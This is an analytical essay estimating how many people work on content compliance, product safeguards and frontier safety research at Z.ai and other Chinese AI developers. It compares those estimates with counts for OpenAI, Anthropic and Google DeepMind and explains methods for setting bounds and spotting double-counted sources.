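Averaging the figures for a company is usually a mistake, because they rarely count the same people. Z.ai's two survey answers, "20~30" and "10+", cover different teams, so their average would describe neither. It is better to keep the tiers separate and give each a lower bound, a central figure and an upper bound.

### Choosing the three numbers

The lower bound counts people whom an outsider could verify individually. It includes employees who publish mainly on safety and named heads of safety teams, but not unfilled vacancies. If papers identify six people and a conference programme identifies four, with two on both lists, the lower bound is eight. A minimum stated by the company can also serve as the lower bound, but it should be labelled "company-reported" because no outsider has checked it.

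The central figure should come from the source that best defines what it counted, including the tier, the date and whether the unit is people or full-time equivalents. If no source defines its count reasonably well, the central figure should stay blank. Readers could mistake the midpoint between two weak bounds for a finding, even though no evidence supports it.

The upper bound comes from the loosest defensible reading of the evidence, such as counting a whole team when only some of its members are known to work on safety. When there are several valid bounds, the most useful are the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound. If the lower bound is above the upper bound, they probably use different definitions or dates, and the estimator needs to find out which before publishing.

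### Errors that sources share

A second source adds confidence only if it could be wrong for a different reason from the first. Suppose two sources each have a 20% chance of overstating a team's size. If their errors are unrelated, the chance that both overstate it is 4%. If the second source repeats the first, the chance is still 20%.

Z.ai's survey answers, its accounts and its sustainability report all come from the company. Zhipu (2026), the Chinese edition of the sustainability report, lists internal statistics among its data sources. A newspaper article that took a staff figure from Z.ai's press office would not independently confirm the survey answer, because both would come from Z.ai. Similarly, Axios reported that Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to the survey in 2026, but it was summarising the Future of Life Institute's index, so the article and the index count as one source.

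Author lists and survey answers have mostly unrelated errors, so it is reassuring when they agree. A company can exaggerate in a survey more easily than it can get ten employees to publish safety papers. Agreement between job adverts and papers is less reassuring, because both miss people who transferred from another team and whose work is unpublished. Both could therefore suggest a tiny safety team at a company that has a large one.

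Some errors move people from one tier to another without changing the total. Z.ai, for example, has a "Blue Team" that runs attack-and-defence tests on its content controls. These people could belong in content compliance or product safeguards. They may also already be part of the Safety Center that the company named in its survey answer, in which case adding them as a separate group would count them twice.

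### Z.ai: product safeguards

In the July 2026 survey, Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center had "10+" technical staff. This answer is the best-defined source and gives a company-reported lower bound of 10. A company with 20 people would probably have written "20+", so the number is most likely between 10 and 19, and about 15 is a reasonable central figure.

The upper bound comes from the earlier answer to the Future of Life Institute, which gave a combined total of 20 to 30 people for the evaluation, safety and post-training teams. On the loosest reading, all 30 are safeguards staff. That answer was about seven months older, and Z.ai grew from more than 800 staff in mid-2025 to 1,094 at the end of the year, a rise of at most 37%. Another rise of that size would turn 30 people into 41, so the upper bound is about 40.

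The range depends most on the assumption that all 30 people worked on safeguards. If the three teams were the same size and only the safety team did this work, the same calculation would give an upper bound of 14 instead of about 40.

Other survey answers are evidence of safeguards work without raising the estimate of safety staff. In its July 2025 response, published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), Z.ai reported a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster for AI safety emergencies, but engineers from any department could take turns on such a roster.

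### Z.ai: frontier safety research

The lower bound for Z.ai is zero because no public source names a frontier safety team there and no count of its safety authors is available. Z.ai may have safety staff, but none have been verified yet.

At least one person at Z.ai does at least a little safety work. The company reported dangerous-capability tests in 2025. The 2026 survey table also includes an answer, apparently from Z.ai, about testing a model after extra training on dangerous tasks. That answer covers at most two risk areas, including "deceptive alignment / autonomy". The Future of Life Institute also credits Z.ai with "some proactive safety research built into products", though it gave the company an F for existential safety.

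For the upper bound, suppose that the evaluation team made up a third of the 30 people and that all its members worked mainly on dangerous capabilities. That would be 10 people, or about 14 after the same allowance for growth. The range is therefore 0 to 14, with no central figure. The headcount depends mostly on whether these tests are anyone's main job. If general evaluation staff run them for a few weeks before each release, the headcount is zero, even though the work adds up to some full-time equivalents.

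The upper bounds for the two technical tiers can't be added because both come from the same 30 people, so the combined range is 10 to 40, not 10 to 54.

### Z.ai: content compliance

Z.ai must have somebody doing this work, because it has to file its models with the regulator. The China Media Project lists its GLM-4.5 among the chatbots approved for use in China. Z.ai describes automated review of all content with manual review of selected material, two levels of checks on its annotators' work, and round-the-clock monitoring of public opinion, but it doesn't say how many people do any of this.

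Its library of sensitive terms has more than 500,000 entries, 50 times the minimum suggested in the national standard. Software can generate variants of a banned phrase with very little work, so this doesn't imply 50 times the staff.

A rough range has to come from assumed workloads. In a low case, Z.ai needs three people. Two label and review safety data, because under the standard, one person can't do both for the same item. The third maintains the keywords and test questions and prepares filings, and software does the rest. In a high case, Z.ai needs 40 people. Fifteen keep three monitoring seats occupied around the clock, 20 label data and review content, and 5 handle the keywords, test questions and filings.

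The result depends mainly on whether Z.ai's own employees do the monitoring and reviewing. If an outside firm did both in the high case, only 5 of the 40 people would remain. The lower half of the range seems more likely to me for Z.ai than it would for a consumer company. Wu and colleagues report that 73.7% of Z.ai's 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure, and those customers may do some of the monitoring themselves.

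| Z.ai, early June 2026 | Low end | Central figure | High end | Assumption that moves it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content compliance | 3 (assumed) | None | 40 (assumed) | Employees do the monitoring and reviewing |
| Product safeguards | 10 (company-reported) | 15 | 40 | All of the "20~30" worked on safeguards |
| Frontier safety research | 0 | None | 14 | Dangerous-capability tests are somebody's main job |
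| The two technical tiers together | 10 (company-reported) | None | 40 | As for product safeguards |

Adding content compliance to the technical tiers gives 13 to 80 people, or about 1% to 7% of the 1,094 permanent employees. That range is too wide to be of much use, and half of the high end comes from assumed workloads. The technical tiers alone make up about 1% to 4%. Z.ai's breakdown of its staff by gender, rank and region adds up to only 937, although a note beside it gives the total as 1,094. Using 937 would raise the shares slightly, but the uncertainty about the teams is much larger.

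Job adverts and papers don't narrow these ranges yet. The web search found no clear safety adverts from Z.ai, but this is weak evidence because the search didn't cover all the company's postings. An author count would help more, because if it identified eleven employees who work mainly on safeguards, we would have a lower bound that anyone could check instead of only the company's claim.

### The six companies compared

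There is more evidence about ByteDance than about any other developer, but it is spread across many parts of the group. Besides the teams in Seed, Flow, Trust & Safety and the data department, its cloud business, Volcano Engine, has published a *Generative AI Security White Paper* (2025) with sections on regulatory compliance, data privacy and technical safeguards. The paper's table of contents lists no section on staffing.

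No company's range in the table below has "moderate" confidence, which would require two sources with unrelated errors. "Low" confidence means that the range depends on one source or on assumptions.

| Company | Evidence available | Tiers it covers | Range | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Survey answers, total staff, descriptions of compliance work | All three, but frontier research only indirectly | Content compliance 3–40; product safeguards 10–40; frontier safety research 0–14 | Low |
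| ByteDance (Seed) | Adverts, press reports, one named team head | Mainly the two technical tiers | At least 1 in the technical tiers, upper bound unknown; content compliance unknown | No range |
| DeepSeek | Job postings, author lists, outside testing | Content compliance, through 18 "Business & Compliance" authors in December 2024 | Unknown | No range |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | The Future of Life Institute's description of a model-level team and a security team | Probably content compliance and product safeguards | Unknown | No range |
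| MiniMax | Total staff, descriptions of monitoring and manual review | Content compliance | Unknown | No range |
| Moonshot | Technicians' remarks to visitors, a briefing on limits to cyber-offence | The two technical tiers, weakly | Unknown | No range |

ByteDance's lower bound is one because Yan Lin, who heads the new safety team, is the only member named in the reports. The true number is surely higher.

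To enter zero rather than "unknown", a counter needs positive evidence of absence, such as a complete staff list with no safety staff on it. In its July 2025 list of survey responses, the Future of Life Institute (2025) printed "None" under DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to show that they had returned no survey. Someone copying the list into a spreadsheet could easily record that as a staff count of zero. Entering 15 for Z.ai and zero for the other five Chinese developers would give an average of 2.5 safeguards staff per company, even though only Z.ai had given a figure.

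Applying Z.ai's percentage to the other companies is no better. Its range of 1% to 4% would give 3 to 12 people at DeepSeek, which has about 300 employees, but that estimate uses no information about DeepSeek's safety work. Content compliance may vary even more between companies if Lingua Sinica is right that each company's culture affects how tightly it controls its models' answers.

### Reporting and updating the estimate

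The result for Z.ai fits in one sentence: "In early June 2026, Z.ai had an estimated 10 to 40 people working mainly on product safeguards or frontier safety research, excluding content compliance, based largely on its own survey answers." A writer with less space can cut the mention of the survey before the tiers, the date or the range.

A new job advert usually changes the notes more than the numbers. If Z.ai advertises for an interpretability researcher, for example, the lower bound for frontier safety research stays at zero because nobody has the job yet. If the advert mentions an existing team of six, the company-reported lower bound becomes six. Once a named researcher announces that they have joined, the verified lower bound becomes one.

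A new survey answer can replace the central figure. If Z.ai next reports 25 people in the Safety Center, the central figure for product safeguards becomes 25, with a new date. This doesn't show that the team grew by ten, because the earlier range already included 25 and the earlier central figure of 15 depended on a guess about how the company rounds. If Z.ai writes "10+" again, the date changes but the confidence stays the same, because the company is repeating its earlier answer.

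Estimates also become outdated as people leave. Z.ai reported 445 departures in 2025 and a turnover rate of 28.64%, which together imply an average workforce of about 1,550. That is far above the year-end total of 1,094, which would give a turnover rate of 41%. At these yearly rates, one or two of every ten people identified in June would have left by December. Hiring may also change the total. Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US* (2026) reports that Z.ai plans to spend the proceeds of a domestic share listing on developing artificial general intelligence.

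### Checking other people's estimates

A brief web search in late 2026 found no published outside estimate of safety staff at any of the six companies. Readers are more likely to meet figures that somebody has adapted from company statements or press reports. An invented example is "Z.ai has 25 AI safety researchers". It has four warning signs:

- **One exact number.** Z.ai has never published the figure 25. It is the midpoint of "20~30".
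- **No tiers.** The original answer included evaluation and post-training teams, and Z.ai declined to describe their work.
- **No date.** The answer dates from late 2025, and the company has since given a different one.
- **A source that cites another summary.** If the writer links to a news article about the index, the reader has to go back to the survey table to discover the first three problems.

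Z.ai's "10+" passes most of these checks because it comes with a type of work, an approximate date and an open upper end, but it is the company's own claim. "20~30" fails the check on tiers and is useful mainly as an upper limit. The figure of 1,000 people at ByteDance fails more badly because it describes data evaluators. An article that reported "ten safety researchers at ByteDance" could cite Seed's own recruitment notice, but it would be counting vacancies.

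## Setting the result beside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Z.ai's range of 10 to 40 technical safety staff is hard to judge without figures for other developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the obvious comparison, but they don't publish their numbers either. In the Future of Life Institute's surveys, OpenAI and Anthropic named their safety teams without giving sizes, and Google DeepMind's answers didn't address the question. Their figures are therefore outsiders' estimates too, and two estimates for OpenAI differ by a factor of 13.

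### The Bloomberg count

Parmy Olson's March 2026 Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), gives what she calls a "rough estimate" of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. According to Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, she found about 373 people working full-time on safety, or about 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

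According to the summary, Olson did not define a safety role or disclose her counting method. The 373 could include alignment researchers, red teamers, trust-and-safety staff and policy specialists, and nobody outside Bloomberg can divide them into tiers.

The split by company is also uncertain. Mentat gives roughly 200 people for OpenAI and two or three for xAI, but does not indicate whether Olson produced those figures. It gives no figures for Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Subtraction leaves about 170 safety staff at those two companies together (373 − 200 − 3), but this estimate is valid only if all the numbers come from one count. If the 200 comes from somewhere else, the subtraction mixes two definitions of safety staff.

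OpenAI had about 4,500 employees at the time, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), an anonymous article about Olson's column. That would make its safety share 200/4,500, or 4.4%. The article gives Anthropic about 1,500 employees, but an Olson column from February, excerpted in englundmacro's *Anthropic has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), gives it roughly 2,000. The higher figure is probably better because its source is known.

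### McAleese's count

Stephen McAleese (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTE) were working on technical AI safety worldwide, including 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. A separate list of governance and policy work adds 10 FTE each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

McAleese looked at each organisation's team page, its staff's LinkedIn profiles and its published work, then made what he described as an intuitive guess. For the large companies he also used their research agendas. He included teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that he may have missed many people who worked on safety only some of the time.

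Several readers thought the company figures were too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. Another was surprised by how few people McAleese had found at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and McAleese agreed that he might have underestimated companies that were growing so fast.

A third reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen since his previous count in 2022, and inferred that he was probably still undercounting the field by 50% to 100%. McAleese replied that part of the rise came from a change in his model. The new version assumes that an organisation has always had its present number of staff, which inflates the early years. The suggested correction is therefore probably too large for 2025. It also concerns the field as a whole, so it doesn't show that any one company's figure is wrong. Doubling the company figures is still a useful test of how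 much an undercount could matter:

| Company | McAleese, 2025 (FTE) | The same, doubled | Mentat, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 30 | About 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 60 | No figure |
| Anthropic | 40 | 80 | No figure |
| xAI | Not listed | – | 2 or 3 |

None of the six Chinese developers appears in McAleese's dataset, and neither does xAI.

### How one company can have 15 or 200

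Growth explains little of the gap for OpenAI. The two counts are only months apart, and even if the safety teams had doubled in that time, 15 people would have become 30. Doubling again to correct for an undercount gives 60, less than a third of 200.

Most of the gap probably comes from how safety work is defined. McAleese was looking for research teams, so his figure is closest to a count of people doing frontier safety research, with some working on jailbreaks and robustness. A count of "safety roles" could also include engineers who build classifiers, investigators who ban abusive accounts, and people who write usage policies. OpenAI needs many such people because it runs one of the world's most widely used chatbots. Chinese rules similarly require popular services to have more monitoring staff than small ones.

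As a partial check, the residual of 170, if valid, is 2.4 times McAleese's combined count of 70 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The ratio for OpenAI is much higher. Either a larger share of OpenAI's safety staff works outside research, or McAleese missed more people there. Both could be true, because a team page and a publication list would show few of the people who run safeguards for a consumer product.

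### What changed in 2026

Both counts are out of date, especially for OpenAI, which reorganised its safety work several times during the year. Intelligibberish reported that OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February and moved the team's seven members to other jobs in the company. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that in July the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving as OpenAI merged safety with research under a new vice-president.

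The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI also named Preparedness in its answer to the 2026 survey, though it may have written that answer before any change to the team.

Suppose a merger moves 30 people from a safety team into ordinary research groups, where they keep their old tasks. A count based on team pages falls by 30, while a count based on people's main jobs stays the same. The main-job count can also fall while the team-page count stays the same, if the team keeps its name but its members gradually take on product work. The same difficulty applies to Z.ai's "Safety Center", which may or may not have absorbed people from other teams.

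Resignations attract attention but have little effect on headcount. In February, researchers who worked on safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic left publicly within days of each other, including Mrinank Sharma, the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). In October, David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Such departures can be serious evidence about how a company treats safety, but one person is 0.5% of a staff of 200, and the company may hire a replacement.

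The workforce totals have changed much more. Anthropic grew from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the figures from the company's registration filing. McAleese's 40 people are 4.3% of the 2024 total, 2% of the roughly 2,000 employees in February 2026 and 0.8% of the September total. The 0.8% figure would wrongly suggest that Anthropic had cut back sharply on safety research, because it divides a 2025 count of safety researchers by a September 2026 workforce. To keep a share of 2%, the company would have needed 106 safety researchers by September.

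OpenAI's safety share could fall without any cut in its safety staff. In March it planned to have 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. If it reached that number with 200 safety staff, their share would drop from 4.4% to 2.5%. Much of that drop may come from sales hiring, since Epoch AI found that sales and related jobs had risen from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's open roles in a year. Research staff would be a better denominator for comparing companies with different sales forces, but neither OpenAI nor Z.ai publishes the figure needed.

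### The comparison, tier by tier

Z.ai is the only Chinese developer with a usable range, so the comparison can't cover China as a whole. The table below divides Z.ai's ranges by its 1,094 permanent employees. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it divides by their total staff in early 2026, 4,500 and 2,000 respectively. The upper figures for frontier safety research are double McAleese's figures.

| Tier | Z.ai: people | Z.ai: share | American companies: people | American companies: share |
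|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content compliance | 3–40 (assumed) | 0.3–3.7% | No count | – |
| Product safeguards | 10–40 | 0.9–3.7% | OpenAI up to 185 | OpenAI up to 4.1% |
| Frontier safety research | 0–14 | 0–1.3% | OpenAI 15–30; Google DeepMind 30–60; Anthropic 40–80 | OpenAI 0.3–0.7%; Anthropic 2–4% |
| The two technical tiers together | 10–40 | 0.9–3.7% | OpenAI 15–200; Anthropic at least 40 | OpenAI 0.3–4.4%; Anthropic at least 2% |

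OpenAI's 185 for product safeguards is the 200 minus McAleese's 15. Both the 185 and the 200 total for the technical tiers are upper bounds, because some of the people counted may be policy staff or moderators. Google DeepMind has no shares in the table because Olson's 11,000 isn't split by company. Subtracting OpenAI's 4,500 and Anthropic's 2,000 leaves about 4,500 for Google DeepMind and xAI together, which is too imprecise to use for either.

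Any total has to exclude content compliance, because nobody has counted the American employees with comparable tasks. Including that tier only for Z.ai would raise its upper limit from 40 people to 80, or from 3.7% to 7.3% of its staff, well above OpenAI's 4.4%.

Mixing definitions can reverse the result, even when every figure comes from a real source. Z.ai's upper limit of 40 technical staff is more than twice McAleese's figure of 15 for OpenAI, but the figure of 200 for OpenAI is 20 times Z.ai's minimum of 10.

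### Differences that hold up

The most certain difference is that Anthropic has more people working on safety than Z.ai in absolute numbers. McAleese's estimate of 40 people at Anthropic covers mainly frontier safety research, and it equals the highest estimate for both of Z.ai's technical tiers. Anthropic also has people working on safeguards, and its workforce has grown several times over. The lead would disappear only if McAleese had overcounted, and the reader who questioned the estimate thought it was too low.

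Google DeepMind also has more frontier safety researchers than Z.ai on any of these figures, at least 30 against at most 14.

The lowest figure for OpenAI's frontier safety research staff is 15 and the highest for Z.ai is 14, but both numbers are too rough for that difference to be meaningful. OpenAI very probably has more people working on product safeguards, since its consumer business is far larger, but no published count confirms this.

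DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax are too small to plausibly have as many safety staff as OpenAI on the broad definition. A safety staff of 200 would be about two-thirds of the workforce at DeepSeek or Moonshot, and nearly half at MiniMax. However, a frontier safety team of 15 would be only about 5% of DeepSeek's employees, and the public evidence can't rule that out. ByteDance and Alibaba are large enough to have more safety staff than any of the American companies, and nobody has published enough to set an upper limit for either.

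The evidence for a gap in shares is much weaker. Z.ai's range of 0.9% to 3.7% for the technical tiers falls within OpenAI's 0.3% to 4.4%, and the four American companies' average of 3.4% is within Z.ai's range. In frontier safety research, OpenAI's share could be higher or lower than Z.ai's. Only Anthropic seems clearly ahead, with at least 2% in early 2026 against at most 1.3% for Z.ai. It may have lost that lead by September, when it would have needed about 70 frontier safety researchers to stay above 1.3%.

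The absolute number of safety staff helps show whether a developer has enough people for the work. Testing whether a model could help to build a biological weapon takes about as much work at a company of 300 as at a company of 5,000, so a small developer with a respectable share may still have too few people to do it properly. The share is a better guide to priorities, because a company with 10 safety researchers out of 300 employees has given up a larger part of its capacity for other work than one with 40 out of 5,300.

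### xAI and Meta

Some American developers also have few safety staff. xAI's two or three people are fewer than the "at least 10" that Z.ai reports, and xAI itself reported only four in a 2025 survey. McAleese found five full-time equivalents on the safety team of Meta's superintelligence lab, which was new at the time. xAI and Meta both have far more money than Z.ai.

These examples also show that an American average is of little use for comparison. Leaving out xAI would hardly change Olson's total of 373 safety staff but would raise the average share of 3.4% somewhat. A Chinese company with a 2% share would be below the four-company average but could still have several times as many safety staff as xAI. Comparing a Chinese company with individual American companies avoids this problem.

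### Safety work without a safety title

Headcount misses safety work by people whose main job is something else. For example, before Moonshot released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

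Engineers who prepare training data could have done this work even if no one at Moonshot had a safety job. Yet the work may have done more to reduce the model's usefulness to attackers than a year of publications by a small safety team would have.

This is a good reason to list such measures beside the headcount, but the headcount is still useful. The example also shows the limits of occasional work, since the new model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Somebody has to decide what to remove, test whether removing it worked, and do the same for the next model. A company with no dedicated staff may skip these steps when a release is late.

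American companies also have safety work done by people who aren't counted as safety staff, which McAleese named as a weakness of his own method. This would distort the comparison only if Chinese developers relied on such work more, which is likely at startups without a separate safety team. An outsider could test this by comparing the safety sections of a company's model reports with its list of safety staff. If the reports describe extensive tests but the list is empty, most of the work is probably shared informally among other staff.

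### Universities and outside testers

Developers' partners at universities and other organisations also do safety work, but they aren't on the developers' payrolls. This could matter more in China, where 20 of the 28 key safety groups in Concordia AI's 2026 edition were at universities. McAleese credits Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University with 10 FTE, the same as Z.ai's reported minimum.

American companies use outside help too. In November 2026 OpenAI described a pilot in which staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out the rules. McAleese estimated 94 FTE for these four organisations in total and 15 for OpenAI. If a tenth of the four organisations' effort went into the OpenAI work, it would add about nine FTE to the company's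 15, an increase of more than 60%. DeepSeek has a similar kind of arrangement with Concordia AI.

Outside researchers should have a separate line in the estimate. They can find problems that employees miss or prefer not to report, but they usually can't delay a release or change how the company trains its next model. Adding them to the staff total would also count them twice in any estimate for the whole field, once at the developer and once at their own employer.

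### Seniority and computing power

Ten experienced researchers with plenty of computing power can do more than ten graduates without it. There is some evidence of a difference in experience. Chinese developers ask for fewer years of experience in their job adverts, and junior technical positions have become a smaller share of Anthropic's hiring, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

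Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated from Anthropic's prospectus that its staff cost an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.28 million a year. MiniMax spent $84 million on 415 employees in 2025, or roughly $202,000 each. On these figures, Anthropic spends about six times as much per employee as MiniMax.

Pay depends on what competitors offer and on the value of a company's shares, so it would be a mistake to multiply Anthropic's safety headcount by six. In the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes, the cost of paying Anthropic's employees in shares rose by $1.9 billion, while cash pay rose by only $510 million. A higher valuation can raise researchers' pay without making them better at interpretability. It would be more useful to count how many members of a team have led safety projects before,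 which author lists can show.

Computing power is a more serious problem for the comparison, because many safety experiments require training or running large models. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, about 35 times what MiniMax spent on all its research and development in 2025. Much of that computing served customers, and the figure doesn't show how much any safety team received, but a safety researcher at Anthropic can probably run experiments that nobody at a Chinese startup could afford. Moonshot's technicians told visitors that limited computing power was why they did little research on superintelligence.

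Headcounts therefore probably understate Anthropic's lead over the Chinese startups in research that needs large experiments. They are a better guide for work such as writing test questions or reading a model's answers, which depends more on staff time than on computing power. ByteDance could be an exception among the Chinese companies if it keeps its promise to give Seed's safety team as much computing power as its frontier-model teams get.

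### Research by AI systems

AI systems now do part of the research, so a small team may accomplish what used to require a large one. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. The ratio covers the whole company, and its safety teams may use agents more or less.

How much this changes a headcount depends on what an agent's hour is worth. If N people each have six hours of agent work for every hour of their own, and an agent's hour is worth a fraction v of a person's, the team's effective size is:

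**N(1 + 6v)**

A team of 20 does the work of 32 people if v is 0.1, and of 80 if v is 0.5. Nobody has measured v for safety research, and it surely varies between tasks. Agents can run a thousand jailbreak attempts overnight, but they may add little to a decision about whether a model is safe to release.

Staff time still limits how much of the agents' work a company can use. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Unread output is a particular problem in safety research, because the agents may be among the systems the researchers are trying to check. A company with 40 people to review the results can supervise more of this work than a company with 10, so headcount is still a partly useful measure.

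Counting people but not agents distorts comparisons over time more than comparisons between companies. If a safety team shrinks from 20 people to 15 while its agents' output doubles, its total effort may well have risen. Chinese developers also use agents, but none of the six has published a ratio of agent hours to employee hours comparable to Anthropic's. Applying Anthropic's ratio to every company would leave their relative sizes unchanged, while applying it only to the American companies would assume a difference that nobody has shown.

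Counting publications avoids some of these problems but creates others. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* measures the share of the companies' published research that is about safety, and attributes Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly to its output in 2023. The analysis gives every publication the same weight, whether it took a week or a year. Its author suggests weighting preprints by their number of authors, which would again mean counting people.
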